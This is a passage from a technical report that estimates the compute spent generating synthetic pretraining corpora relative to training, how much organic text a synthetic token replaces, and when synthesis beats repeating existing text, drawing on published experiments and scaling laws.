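| GLM-4.5 reasoning data | 500 billion | 32 billion active (assumed) | 90,000 (estimated) | 3.2 × 10^22 | 0.82 |
| Data for Trinity Large | Over 8 trillion | 3 billion (assumed) | 270,000 (estimated) | 9.6 × 10^22 | 0.15 |

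*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the FinePhrase paper, reports the GPU-hours used for Cosmopedia, REWIRE and FinePhrase. Based on these figures, utilisation works out to about 12% for FinePhrase, about 9% for REWIRE and less than 4% for Cosmopedia. Cosmopedia needed about a fifth of FinePhrase's FLOP but more than two thirds of its GPU-hours. Cosmopedia's generator is a sparse model, and the software for running such models was probably less efficient in early 2024.

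Of the corpora with reported GPU-hours, REWIRE used by far the most per token. Its 70-billion-parameter model generated about 1.1 million tokens per GPU-hour, while SmolLM2 generated 33 million for FinePhrase. This 30-fold difference in throughput is somewhat smaller than the 41-fold difference in model size.

FinePhrase probably took more GPU time than the estimated 14,700 hours, which is the corpus size divided by the benchmark speed. At that speed, the job would have taken about six days on 100 GPUs. According to Hugging Face's guide, it took closer to two weeks because of restarts, failed workers and competition for the cluster. If all 100 GPUs were reserved throughout, the job used about 33,600 GPU-hours, or 2.3 times the estimate.

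Processing the same documents repeatedly took 56% of the FLOP used to generate FinePhrase. The source sample has about 350 billion tokens in 339 million documents. Hugging Face ran its four prompts as separate jobs, so SmolLM2 processed about 1.4 trillion input tokens to generate 486 billion. Putting each document before the instruction and reusing its key-value cache for all four rewrites would have avoided the repeated processing. This would have saved a smaller share of GPU time than of FLOP, because GPUs process input tokens much more efficiently than they generate output tokens.

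Hugging Face used far more compute to find a good recipe for FinePhrase than to generate the final corpus. Its 90 experiments took 12.7 GPU-years, or about 111,000 GPU-hours, which is more than seven times the hours calculated for generating FinePhrase. Other developers can now use the results without repeating the experiments, but a company that keeps its recipes secret has to include its own experiments in the total compute for its data.

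The size of the Nemotron-CC corpus is well documented, but its cost is not. Su and colleagues write that DCLM contains only about 1 trillion unique tokens and FineWeb-Edu about 0.2 trillion, so a long training run would have to repeat them many times. NVIDIA has since added the method to its data-curation software and advertises that customers can use it to generate 2 trillion tokens. Hugging Face lists the generator as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, but that model came out in 2025, after the original corpus, so the listing probably refers to a later version. With 3 billion active parameters instead of 12 billion, the FLOP and ρ in the table would fall by a factor of four.

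The Chinese company Z.ai generated the 500 billion reasoning tokens for the GLM-4.5 models and used them in mid-training, a stage between the main pretraining and fine-tuning. The estimate for this corpus is the least certain in the table. If the generator was as large as the model trained on the text, generation alone took a third as many FLOP as training on the text once. If Z.ai kept only a quarter of the output, generation took four times as many FLOP as that. The GPU-hours would probably rise even more, because the caches for long reasoning fill memory.

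### SYNTH, the best-documented case

According to Pleias's full account of the GPU time behind SYNTH, producing the final corpus took 6,145 H100-hours. The earlier FinePhrase paper had put the figure at 4,000. The whole project took 16,044 hours, including 10,804 for generation and 4,936 for training. If producing the final corpus was nearly all generation, about 4,700 more hours of generation went into drafts and experiments.

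The researchers didn't track utilisation for every job, so they assumed 20%, which turns 6,145 hours into about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP. By their comparison, Meta used 164 times as much compute to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

The FLOP formula gives a lower number. For the main part of the corpus, a 12-billion-parameter model based on Gemma 3 read each source passage about 100 times and generated a different question each time. A second model then generated the reasoning and the answer from the question, that passage and a related one. The passages total about 80 million tokens, so the two models read roughly 24 billion tokens to generate 80 billion. If the second model also has 12 billion parameters, that takes 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and utilisation would be 11% instead of 20%.

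The true figure may lie between the two. Some of SYNTH's tasks give the generator up to ten passages to read, and the formula doesn't count any text that Pleias threw away. An estimate within a factor of two is good enough for most planning, and it suggests the formula works reasonably well when the sizes of the generators are known.

Pleias divided the 6,145 hours of generation equally among the four models it trained on the corpus, or 1,536 hours each. Training the model with 594 million parameters took 843 hours, so generation accounts for 65% of its total of 2,379 hours. If Pleias had trained only this model, generation would have taken more than seven times as many hours as training.

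Training the smallest model took about 11 hours on 16 GPUs, or 176 GPU-hours. An equal split of the generation GPU-hours gives it nearly nine times that. Splitting them in proportion to training FLOP would give it about 280 and the 594-million-parameter model about 2,600. Both methods are valid, but published shares of this kind depend heavily on which one is used.

Pleias also trained two models of the same design on organic text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. Training them took about 945 and 1,019 GPU-hours, including a short fine-tuning stage. The SYNTH model took about two and a half times as many hours in total. It scored 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests, while the other two scored 26.1% and 25.1%, roughly what guessing would give.

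The paper describes this as a comparison at equal compute, but it counts only the compute for training, not generation. Extra training would probably not have helped the Wikipedia model much, since it had already trained on its 9 billion tokens about 17 times. The PDF model had trained on its text only 1.2 times and might have gained more. Even so, the 17-point gap seems too large for another 1,400 GPU-hours to close.

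The GPU-hours also exclude work done with a much larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pleias used it to write examples for training its generators, which took about 81,000 requests and 133 million output tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that output would cost about $1,300. Renting H100s at $3 an hour to generate the final corpus would cost about $18,400, so the Gemini examples would add about 7%.

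### Eight trillion tokens for Trinity

The largest synthetic corpus with a published breakdown is the one DatologyAI made for Arcee's Trinity models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* lists about 1 trillion tokens of multilingual text and 800 billion of code, in addition to rephrased web text. Its data section doesn't include the name of the generator model or the number of GPU-hours used, so the cost has to be estimated.

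Trinity Large has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DatologyAI's own experiments in *BeyondWeb* showed little benefit from generators above 3 billion parameters, so 3 billion is a reasonable guess for the size of its generator. If it read one token for each token it wrote, 8 trillion tokens took 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 7% of the training compute. With other generators, the share would be:

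| Assumed generator | FLOP for 8 trillion tokens | Share of Trinity Large's training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.2 × 10^22 | 2.4% |
| 3 billion | 9.6 × 10^22 | 7.2% |
| 8 billion | 2.6 × 10^23 | 19% |
| 70 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 169% |

If DatologyAI threw away half of what it generated, these shares would double.

The model also didn't train on all of the text. DatologyAI prepared a mixture of 20 trillion tokens, and Arcee sampled 17 trillion from it. If all 8 trillion synthetic tokens were in the mixture, the model trained on about 6.8 trillion of them. Counting the unused synthetic text raises ρ from 0.15 to 0.18 for the 3-billion-parameter generator, though that text could still be used to train another model.

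Generating the data with a 4-billion-parameter model would need about 10% as many FLOP as training Trinity Large, but about 22% as many GPU-hours. Hugging Face didn't list a speed for a 3-billion-parameter model, so this estimate uses Qwen3-4B, which is close in size. At its speed, generating 8 trillion tokens would take about 275,000 H100-hours. Training Trinity Large on H100s at 30% utilisation would take about 1.24 million. Arcee trained on 2,048 of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, so the actual training hours were different.

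An hour of GPU time can cost less for generation than for training. Training a large model needs thousands of identical chips with fast connections between them, and one failure can stop the whole run. Generation splits into independent jobs that can run on almost any GPU with enough memory. DatologyAI's system combines several types of GPU across different clusters, and Hugging Face made FinePhrase on spare capacity. Developers can therefore generate text months before they need it, using older or otherwise idle chips.

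### The price of a trillion tokens

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it charged $15 per million output tokens, and half that for batch jobs that could wait up to a day. Generating a trillion tokens at the batch price would have cost $7.5 million, and processing a trillion tokens of source text as input would have added $2.5 million.

Running an open model on rented chips is now much cheaper. The table combines the speeds and GPU-hours reported above with the rental price in Hugging Face's guide, $3 per H100-hour.

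| Generator | H100-hours per trillion tokens | Price per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, batch service, 2024 | Not public | $7.5 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B, as used for REWIRE | 880,000 | $2.6 million |
| Gemma-3-27B | 161,000 | $480,000 |
| Pleias's generators for SYNTH | 77,000 | $230,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45,000 | $136,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43,000 | $129,000 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30,000 | $91,000 |

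The price for gpt-oss-120b is about 55 times lower than for GPT-4o, but the two aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's price included its profit and the cost of keeping the service available, while the rental prices leave out engineers, storage, failed jobs and experiments. If FinePhrase really occupied 100 GPUs for two weeks, SmolLM2's price was about $210,000 per trillion tokens instead of $91,000. The figures for SYNTH are the better guide to the cost of a full job because they come from cluster records, not a benchmark.

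If a developer keeps only one in four of gpt-oss-120b's outputs, the price rises to about $545,000 per trillion tokens kept, excluding the cost of checking the outputs. Long reasoning would raise it further because batches would be smaller.

Training a model with 13 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 73,000 H100-hours at 30% utilisation, which would cost $219,000 at the same rental price. Generating those tokens would cost 41% of that amount with SmolLM2, 62% with gpt-oss-120b, 2.2 times that amount with Gemma-3-27B, and 34 times with GPT-4o at its 2024 batch price.

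## How much organic text a synthetic token replaces

Generating a trillion tokens with SmolLM2 costs about $91,000. That is good value if they can replace a trillion tokens of human writing, but not if they improve a model no more than another pass over text it has already seen. The replacement value, $v$, is the number of fresh organic tokens that one synthetic token is worth in training. Published experiments imply values from about 0.03 to 28. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tests used and in the quality of the organic text in the comparison.

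### Measuring replacement value

Suppose a developer trains a model on $D$ organic tokens and $S$ synthetic ones, and a model of the same size needs $D_{\text{eq}}$ tokens of fresh organic text to do equally well. Then

$$v = \frac{D_{\text{eq}} - D}{S}$$

If 100 billion organic tokens plus 50 billion synthetic ones do as well as 125 billion organic ones, $v$ is 0.5.

"Equally well" can mean the same loss on held-out text or the same benchmark score. The most direct way to find $D_{\text{eq}}$ is to train on more and more organic text until the results match. Researchers often report this as a speed-up $k$, meaning that the organic run needs $k$ times as many tokens as the mixture. If a share $s$ of the mixture is synthetic, then

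$$v = \frac{k - 1 + s}{s}$$

A data-bound developer can't use the direct method, because it needs more organic text than the developer has. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* instead fits a loss formula to small runs on fresh text, then uses it to calculate how many fresh tokens would have produced the same loss as each run with repeated or paraphrased text. The paper calls the result token effectiveness, which is the same quantity as $v$.

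Converting loss into tokens magnifies errors because, in that fit, halving the part of the loss that depends on data takes 4.9 times as many tokens. The formula's predicted loss for a single-pass run is typically off by about 4%. For a model with 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens, an error of that size would make $D_{\text{eq}}$ about 30% too low or 50% too high.

The choice of test can raise or lower $v$. Held-out text from the same source as the organic corpus favors organic text, because rewrites have a different style. Question-and-answer benchmarks favor synthetic text in the same format, even if the model has learned no new facts from it. This effect of format probably explains the uneven results of the table rewrites in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*.

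Leaked test questions don't seem to explain such gains. The researchers found 735 documents per billion tokens of rephrased text that overlapped with benchmarks, compared with 841 in the source web pages. But their audit looked for shared runs of words, so it would have missed a paraphrased question.

### What a third of rephrased text is worth

Kang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their organic text was unfiltered Common Crawl. They used Mistral-7B to generate three kinds of synthetic text: rewrites in polished prose, rewrites as questions and answers, and textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. They measured loss on 15 collections of English text without code or mathematics.

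At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. With $s = 1/3$, that gives a $v$ of 13 to 28. But training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, so $v$ was at most about 1. The value of a synthetic token evidently depends on the text it is mixed with. Rewrites are cleaner than raw web pages but have a slightly narrower vocabulary, and a mixture probably gets some of the advantages of both.

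Values as high as 28 also reflect how poor unfiltered web text is. Filtering alone can make organic text several times more efficient, and a developer who already filters has less to gain from rewriting. Roberts and colleagues found that rewrites helped less when the organic text came from DCLM than when it came from FineWeb-Edu. If 40% of the mixture in *BeyondWeb* was synthetic, the formula converts its 7.7-fold speed-up to a $v$ of about 18, but part of that speed-up came from better source pages.

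Kang and colleagues' fitted formulas also give mixtures a lower irreducible loss than web text alone. If that is right, beyond some point no amount of raw web text could match the mixture, and $v$ would have no upper limit. An infinite $v$ would mean that raw web pages are the wrong training text for doing well on those 15 collections, not that a few rewrites could replace the whole web.

Textbook chapters did much worse. Training on them alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks reached a lower loss than web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did not. The one-third mixture's advantage also seemed to shrink as the models grew. A 7-billion-parameter model generated these chapters largely from memory, and a more knowledgeable model might have produced better ones.

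Roberts and colleagues provide a cleaner measurement, because two of their largest models had the same size and trained on the same number of tokens. One trained only on educational web pages, while the other trained on text that was 32% rewrites. On C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, the two models' losses were 0.827 and 0.828 bits per byte, so a rewrite was worth almost exactly as much as the fresh organic text it replaced. The model with rewrites was about 1% better on scientific papers and Wikipedia articles.

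The loss on code fell from 1.106 to 0.694. The code collection alone accounts for a third of the average improvement across the 16 test collections, and most of the rest comes from social media, forums and one broad web mixture. On the kind of text the organic corpus already covered well, $v$ was close to 1.

The best share of synthetic text depends on the test too. Kang and colleagues, who measured loss, put it at about 30% for rephrased text, although their finer search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* used benchmark scores instead. Every share from 10% to 90% beat the baseline, and the best was between 60% and 80%. The scaling law that Roberts and colleagues fitted also suggests that the test matters. At large budgets, its best share levels off at 32% for general web text and 77% for question answering, but reaches 100% for mathematics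 and code.

### Generating new documents or repeating old ones

For a developer short of organic text, the alternative to synthetic text is usually to train on the same organic text again. Yang and colleagues compared the two using Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, a method from Apple and Stanford in which a model learns to write one document from a related one. In their smaller experiment, they trained three 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each. The baseline model repeated 10 billion distinct organic tokens 20 times. The second model trained on the same organic tokens 12.5 times and on 75 billion generated tokens once. The third, the "oracle", had 200 billion distinct organic tokens.

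The generated text raised average accuracy on six question-answering tests from 47.7% to 50.0%, closing 42% of the gap to the oracle's 53.2%. In the larger experiment, which used a trillion training tokens but only 50 billion distinct organic ones, 125 billion generated tokens closed 48% of the gap to the oracle. The oracle for that run had only 482 billion distinct tokens, so it trained on each about twice.

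The first extra organic tokens would help much more than the last, so these percentages aren't values of $v$. The next table gives a rough conversion, which assumes that results improve in proportion to the logarithm of the number of distinct tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

| Training tokens | Test | Share of gap closed | Equivalent distinct organic tokens | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
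| 200 billion | Question answering | 42% | 35 billion | 0.3 |
| 200 billion | Perplexity on web text | 52% | 48 billion | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | Question answering | 48% | 150 billion | 0.8 |
| 1 trillion | Perplexity on web text | 17% | 73 billion | 0.2 |

The estimates are probably too high. Training on the same text a few times works nearly as well as training on fresh text, so most of the gap would close with much less fresh text than the oracle's full supply. At the larger scale, $v$ rises on one test but falls on the other.

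Part of the disagreement is noise. Yang and colleagues also trained one model on 400 billion distinct tokens and another on two passes over 200 billion tokens. The two had almost the same average accuracy but differed by 3 points on one test and 5 on another. At the trillion-token scale, the average gain from generated text was only 0.84 points. The perplexity results are smoother and suggest that the benefit had become small.

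Yang and colleagues call the comparison compute-matched, but they match only the number of training tokens. If the generator read about as many tokens as it wrote, generation would add about 25% to the training FLOP in the smaller experiment and 8% in the larger one. The generator was trained starting from the finished baseline model, so a developer without one would need a full extra training run.

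With that much compute, the developer could instead train a model twice as large. Yang and colleagues tried this in the smaller experiment. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on repeated organic text gained 2.7 points in average accuracy, against 2.3 for the 3-billion-parameter model trained with generated text. The larger model did worse on web-text perplexity, and it would need more compute to run after training. The two methods might work well together. *Continually self-improving AI*, a 2026 write-up of the same method, extends the experiments to 6-billion-parameter models.

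Repeating organic text is a better alternative to generating synthetic text for some subjects than for others. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), repeating mathematical text worked fairly well as a substitute for distinct text. Two passes over Wikipedia did little harm, but more than two made the loss much worse. Rewriting an encyclopedia may therefore help more than rewriting a collection of mathematics.

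### Can generated text contain anything new?

The data processing inequality suggests that $v$ should be zero when the generator trained only on the developer's own corpus. Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $X$ the organic corpus and $Y$ the generated text. Then $I(W;X,Y) = I(W;X)$, where $I$ is the information the text contains about the world, so adding $Y$ to the corpus adds no such information.

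The argument is correct about facts, but it would also rule out any benefit from a second pass over the same text, which adds no information and still improves models. The theorem applies to an ideal learner with unlimited compute, while a real model learns only part of what a corpus contains.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) tries to make this difference precise with a measure called epiplexity, which is how much a learner with limited compute can extract from data. It leaves out content that looks random to such a learner. Under this kind of measure, processing data can increase what a model can learn from it. For example, a list of large numbers already determines their prime factors, but a model would learn the factors far more easily from a list that states them.

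Language models often need this kind of help. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on "A is B" may fail to infer "B is A". A rewrite that states the fact in the other direction therefore helps the model a lot, even though an ideal reader would learn nothing new from it. Their method applies the same idea to connections between documents. For example, their generator used a post recommending coffee houses in San Diego to write an essay on espresso machines and a comparison of the city's coffee culture with New York's.

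Some of the connections a generator adds are false. An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of the organic documents. The rate was probably lower in the larger experiment because its generator had five times as much distinct organic text to learn from.

The argument also fails when the generator has trained on something the developer's corpus lacks. SmolLM2 had trained on collections of code and mathematics that FineWeb-Edu doesn't contain. When Roberts and colleagues trained a model only on SmolLM2's rewrites, its loss was 0.80 bits per byte on mathematics and 0.53 on code, compared with 1.33 and 1.04 when they trained on the original pages. The pages can't have supplied all of that improvement. A developer who could train on SmolLM2's collections would probably gain much less from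 the rewrites, and a frontier developer usually has all the text that its generator trained on.

External checks can also add information. If a fraction $y$ of candidates pass a test, learning that a particular one passed provides $\log_2(1/y)$ bits, which is 2 bits at a yield of 25% and about 10 bits at one in 1,000. When the check is a laboratory measurement or a user's report that a repair worked, those bits are new information about the world. A proof checker provides no new information to an ideal reader, since the axioms already determine which proofs are valid, but it gives the model the result of a search that the model couldn't have done during training. In both cases the information takes a lot of compute to obtain, because a low yield means generating many candidates for each one kept.

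### Model collapse

So far, $v$ describes one round of training. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeated rounds can lead to model collapse.

When models train on synthetic text, rare facts are lost first. Suppose a model reproduces facts about as often as they occur in its training text, and a particular fact appears on average once in the corpus it generates. The corpus then has a 37% chance of not containing the fact at all, in which case the next model can't learn it. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, the chance of losing the fact within ten generations is 84%.

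Keeping the old text limits how much error builds up. For example, one could estimate the average height of a population from 1,000 people, draw 1,000 artificial heights around that estimate, and estimate again. If each new sample replaces the last, every round adds an equally large random error, so after ten estimates the variance of the error is ten times what it was after the first. If each new sample is added to the earlier ones, the second round's error counts for only half, the third round's for a third, and so on. The variance then grows as $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$, which never exceeds 1.65 times its first value.

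*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that models don't collapse when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data rather than replacing it. Later theoretical work mostly agrees that the danger lies in replacement. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for simple bell-curve models, that replacing all the real data must lead to collapse, while keeping even 1% of it changes the outcome qualitatively. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable only if the share of real data is high enough.

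Other results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong" model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, because if a fixed share of the data has a systematic error, adding more data with the same error doesn't average it out. In that case, $v$ would fall to zero or below once a corpus was large enough.

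Kang and colleagues object that this theory rests on simplified models such as regression, and that its language experiment used a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. In their own runs, rephrased text showed no sign of such harm, even at shares far above 0.1%, but the textbook mixtures showed some of the predicted pattern. The source of the text may explain the difference, since a rewrite of a rare page keeps its rare facts, while a model generating text from what it learned in training tends to omit them.

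Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. *Context Collapse* also reports a complaint that researchers use the term for several different failures. In one, a model loses particular abilities but keeps a good average score. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that accumulated synthetic data could make a model better at what it already did well and worse at what it did badly. That experiment was on fine-tuning, but the same could happen in pretraining, and an average loss wouldn't reveal it.

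Another possible defense is to check the generated text, as studied in papers such as *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025). Keeping real data in the mixture is simpler, but it's getting harder to know which data is real. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages archived before 2023 to reduce model-written text in their organic corpus, but a developer who needs recent facts can't rely on those pages alone.

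### Why the sixteenth version is worth less than the first

Even without collapse, each additional rewrite of a document has less left to teach. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* measured this with up to 16 paraphrases per document. If $r$ is the number of synthetic tokens per organic token, the paper's formula for their average value is

$$v = \frac{R^*}{r}\left(1 - e^{-r/R^*}\right)$$

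However many paraphrases the developer generates, they are never worth more than $R^*$ times the original corpus. $R^*$ falls as models grow and as they train on more organic tokens per parameter. The next table gives $v$, calculated from the published fit for models with 20 organic tokens per parameter, assuming that paraphrases are as long as their sources.

| Paraphrases per document | $v$, 100 million parameters | 600 million | 7 billion (extrapolated) |
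|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.007 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Ceiling $R^*$ | 7.4 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

For the 600-million-parameter model, even unlimited paraphrasing would be worth less than one more corpus of the same size, while repeating the original text could be worth up to about 4. Repetition would therefore help more and take less compute. Later paraphrases also add much less than the average. In the 100-million-parameter column, 16 paraphrases are worth an average of 0.41 each, but a seventeenth would be worth only about 0.11.

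The 7-billion column is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the fit had 600 million parameters. It also conflicts with the 22-billion-parameter run by Roberts and colleagues, in which rewrites were worth at least about as much as fresh text. Differences between the experiments could explain some of the conflict. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* measured loss on held-out documents from its own organic corpus, which favors repetition. Roberts and colleagues had plenty of organic text and tested on many collections that it covered poorly. It is unclear which experiment is the better guide for a frontier model, but a developer shouldn't count on $v$ staying near 1 when the organic text runs out.

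The value of $v$ also falls with more versions in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. Simple rephrasing was as effective as having 1.48 times as much organic text. If that took the full 32 rewrites per document, at 708 tokens per rewrite and 1,243 per source document, there were about 18 synthetic tokens for every organic one. Dividing the gain of 0.48 by 18 then gives a $v$ of about 0.03.

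Developers can raise data efficiency somewhat by changing how they use the rewrites. Joining the rewrites of one source into a single long document, a "megadoc", raised it to 1.64, and inserting generated reasoning into documents raised it to 1.80. The best method's loss was 0.02 lower than that of simple rephrasing with 4 versions per document, and 0.07 lower with 32. SynPro, introduced in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, achieved a larger gain, with up to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as simple repetition.

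Drawing on several documents for each new text also delays saturation. Qin, Dong and colleagues (*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, 2025) had a generator extract the concepts in mathematical web pages, combine concepts that often occur together, and write new questions about them. In one test, they used only 2,000 source pages and generated up to 150 questions per page. Rephrasing existing questions stopped improving the trained model as the dataset grew, but questions based on new combinations of concepts were still improving it at 150 per page. Two thousand pages contain far more pairs of concepts than single concepts, so this method takes longer to run out of material.

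Qin and colleagues also estimated where the gains level off. They fine-tuned models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on up to 4.5 billion synthetic tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 71.3% on the MATH benchmark. Their fitted curves suggest that progress slows after about 300 billion tokens, with the 8-billion-parameter model nearing its limit at 1 trillion and the 3-billion-parameter model at 4 trillion.

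Those numbers extrapolate far beyond the data. The 300-billion-token point is 67 times the size of the largest run, and at a trillion tokens the curves show the 3-billion model overtaking the 8-billion one, which is hard to believe. The experiment also covers only fine-tuning on one subject and doesn't compare synthetic text with fresh organic text, so it can't provide a value of $v$. SYNTH's benchmark results can't either, because its generators had been trained on information that its sources didn't contain.

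None of these experiments compares trillions of synthetic tokens with an equal amount of fresh organic text. The 22-billion-parameter model trained on only about 75 billion tokens, and Yang and colleagues' trillion-token run included 125 billion synthetic ones. Kang and colleagues say that their trends still need testing above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Measuring $v$ for a model like Trinity Large would mean training a second copy without the synthetic text, which would take another 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer would also need some 7 trillion tokens of equally good organic text to replace the synthetic text.

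## The ratio at which synthetic data stops paying

A developer with spare compute and little text left can generate new text or train again on the old text. To compare the two, the developer needs the generation-to-training ratio, ρ, the replacement value, $v$, and one more number. Let $w$ be the worth of the best token the developer already has, also measured in fresh organic tokens. A synthetic token takes $1 + \rho$ times as much compute as an existing one, because the developer has to make and check it before training on it. Synthesis therefore gives more value per FLOP if $v/(1+\rho)$ is greater than $w$, or

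$$\rho < \frac{v}{w} - 1$$

While fresh organic text remains, $w$ is 1 and $v$ must exceed $1 + \rho$. For a trained model with 13 billion active parameters, each token rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter generator ($\rho = 0.15$) must be worth more than 1.15 fresh tokens. With a 70-billion-parameter generator ($\rho = 3.6$), it must be worth more than 4.6. Rewrites might be worth enough if the alternative is unfiltered web text or if the organic corpus has little on a subject such as code. But $v$ is rarely much above 1 when the alternative is well-filtered text on the same subjects, so the developer should use up that text first.

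Once fresh text runs out, the best existing token is one the model has already trained on, and $w$ is the value of training on it again.

### What one more repetition is worth

The usual estimate of $w$ comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained once on 178 billion. With more repetition the gains shrank and eventually stopped. The researchers described this with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss:

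$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of distinct tokens, and $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and its fitted value is about 15.4 repetitions. The slope of this curve, $w = e^{-R/R^*}$, is the value of the next repeated token relative to a new one. It is 0.77 after 4 repetitions, 0.38 after 15 and 0.07 after 40. A trillion distinct tokens, however often they are repeated, are worth at most 16.4 trillion distinct tokens.

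The next table applies the break-even rule to these values and gives the highest ρ at which synthetic text is worth using. It is the report's own illustration, with $v$ held constant. "None" means that synthetic text wouldn't be worth using even if generating it took no compute.

| $v$ | Fresh text left | After 4 repetitions | After 15 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | None | None | 0.34 |
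| 0.3 | None | None | None | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | None | None | 0.32 | 5.7 |
| 0.7 | None | None | 0.85 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 26 |

With $v$ at 0.7, the threshold after 4 repetitions is slightly below zero, so no rephraser is worth its compute. After 15 repetitions, the threshold is high enough to justify a rephraser with 3 billion parameters, or one with 8 billion and a ρ of 0.41, but not one with 70 billion. After 40, it is high enough for all three. If $v$ is only 0.3, none of them is worth its compute after 15 repetitions.

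The rule also gives the number of repetitions after which a generator becomes worthwhile, which is $R^*\ln((1+\rho)/v)$. With $v$ at 0.7, that is about 8 repetitions for the 3-billion-parameter rephraser and 29 for the 70-billion-parameter one. A generator that reasons at length, with a $\rho$ of 21, would need 53, although its $v$ is probably higher than 0.7 on the hard problems it is meant for. A developer who is short of GPU time should use the ratio in GPU-hours instead. That ratio is about 0.45 for the small rephraser, which makes it worthwhile after 11 repetitions.

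### Why repetition may run out sooner

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that loss started to rise after too many epochs, which cannot happen under the 2023 law. They point out that Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out when fitting that law.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. The simplest version of their law counts repeated tokens as fresh ones and then adds a fourth term:

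$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

$P$ is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the number of parameters per distinct token, so a larger model overfits sooner on the same text. Such penalties fit even the 2023 data better than the original law does.

Lovelace and colleagues also trained the models that the competing laws predicted would be best. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 law gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, while the most detailed version of the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller one, so a larger model can be a better use of spare compute than more repetition.

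Chai and Haoyi Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. For each model size, they trained models for one epoch on increasing amounts of fresh text, then found how much fresh text gave the same loss as each run with repeated text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value over all repetitions fell to half a fresh token after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 law, the average would fall to half only after about 25 repetitions.

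This is compatible with the finding that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text, because loss falls so slowly with more data that a tiny difference in loss corresponds to many tokens. Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that four epochs at about 20 tokens per parameter raise the loss by only 0.01 bits per byte.

The best number of epochs depends on whether the amount of distinct text grows with the model. With a billion distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong found the lowest loss after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed close to 4. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also disputes that one constant fits every corpus. It reports that larger datasets tolerated more repetition in runs of 100 epochs on 0.2 to 2 billion distinct tokens.

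*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* also finds that the constant varies, but in its fit, repeated tokens lose value faster when a model has more tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong measured the opposite, and suspect that calculating token values from a fitted formula caused the difference. At 20 tokens per parameter, the fit gives an $R^*$ of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters, and about 1.5 when extrapolated to 7 billion. With an $R^*$ of 4, the threshold for a $v$ of 0.7 is already 0.9 after 4 repetitions. But the same fit gives paraphrases a very low value at these sizes, so it hardly supports generating them.

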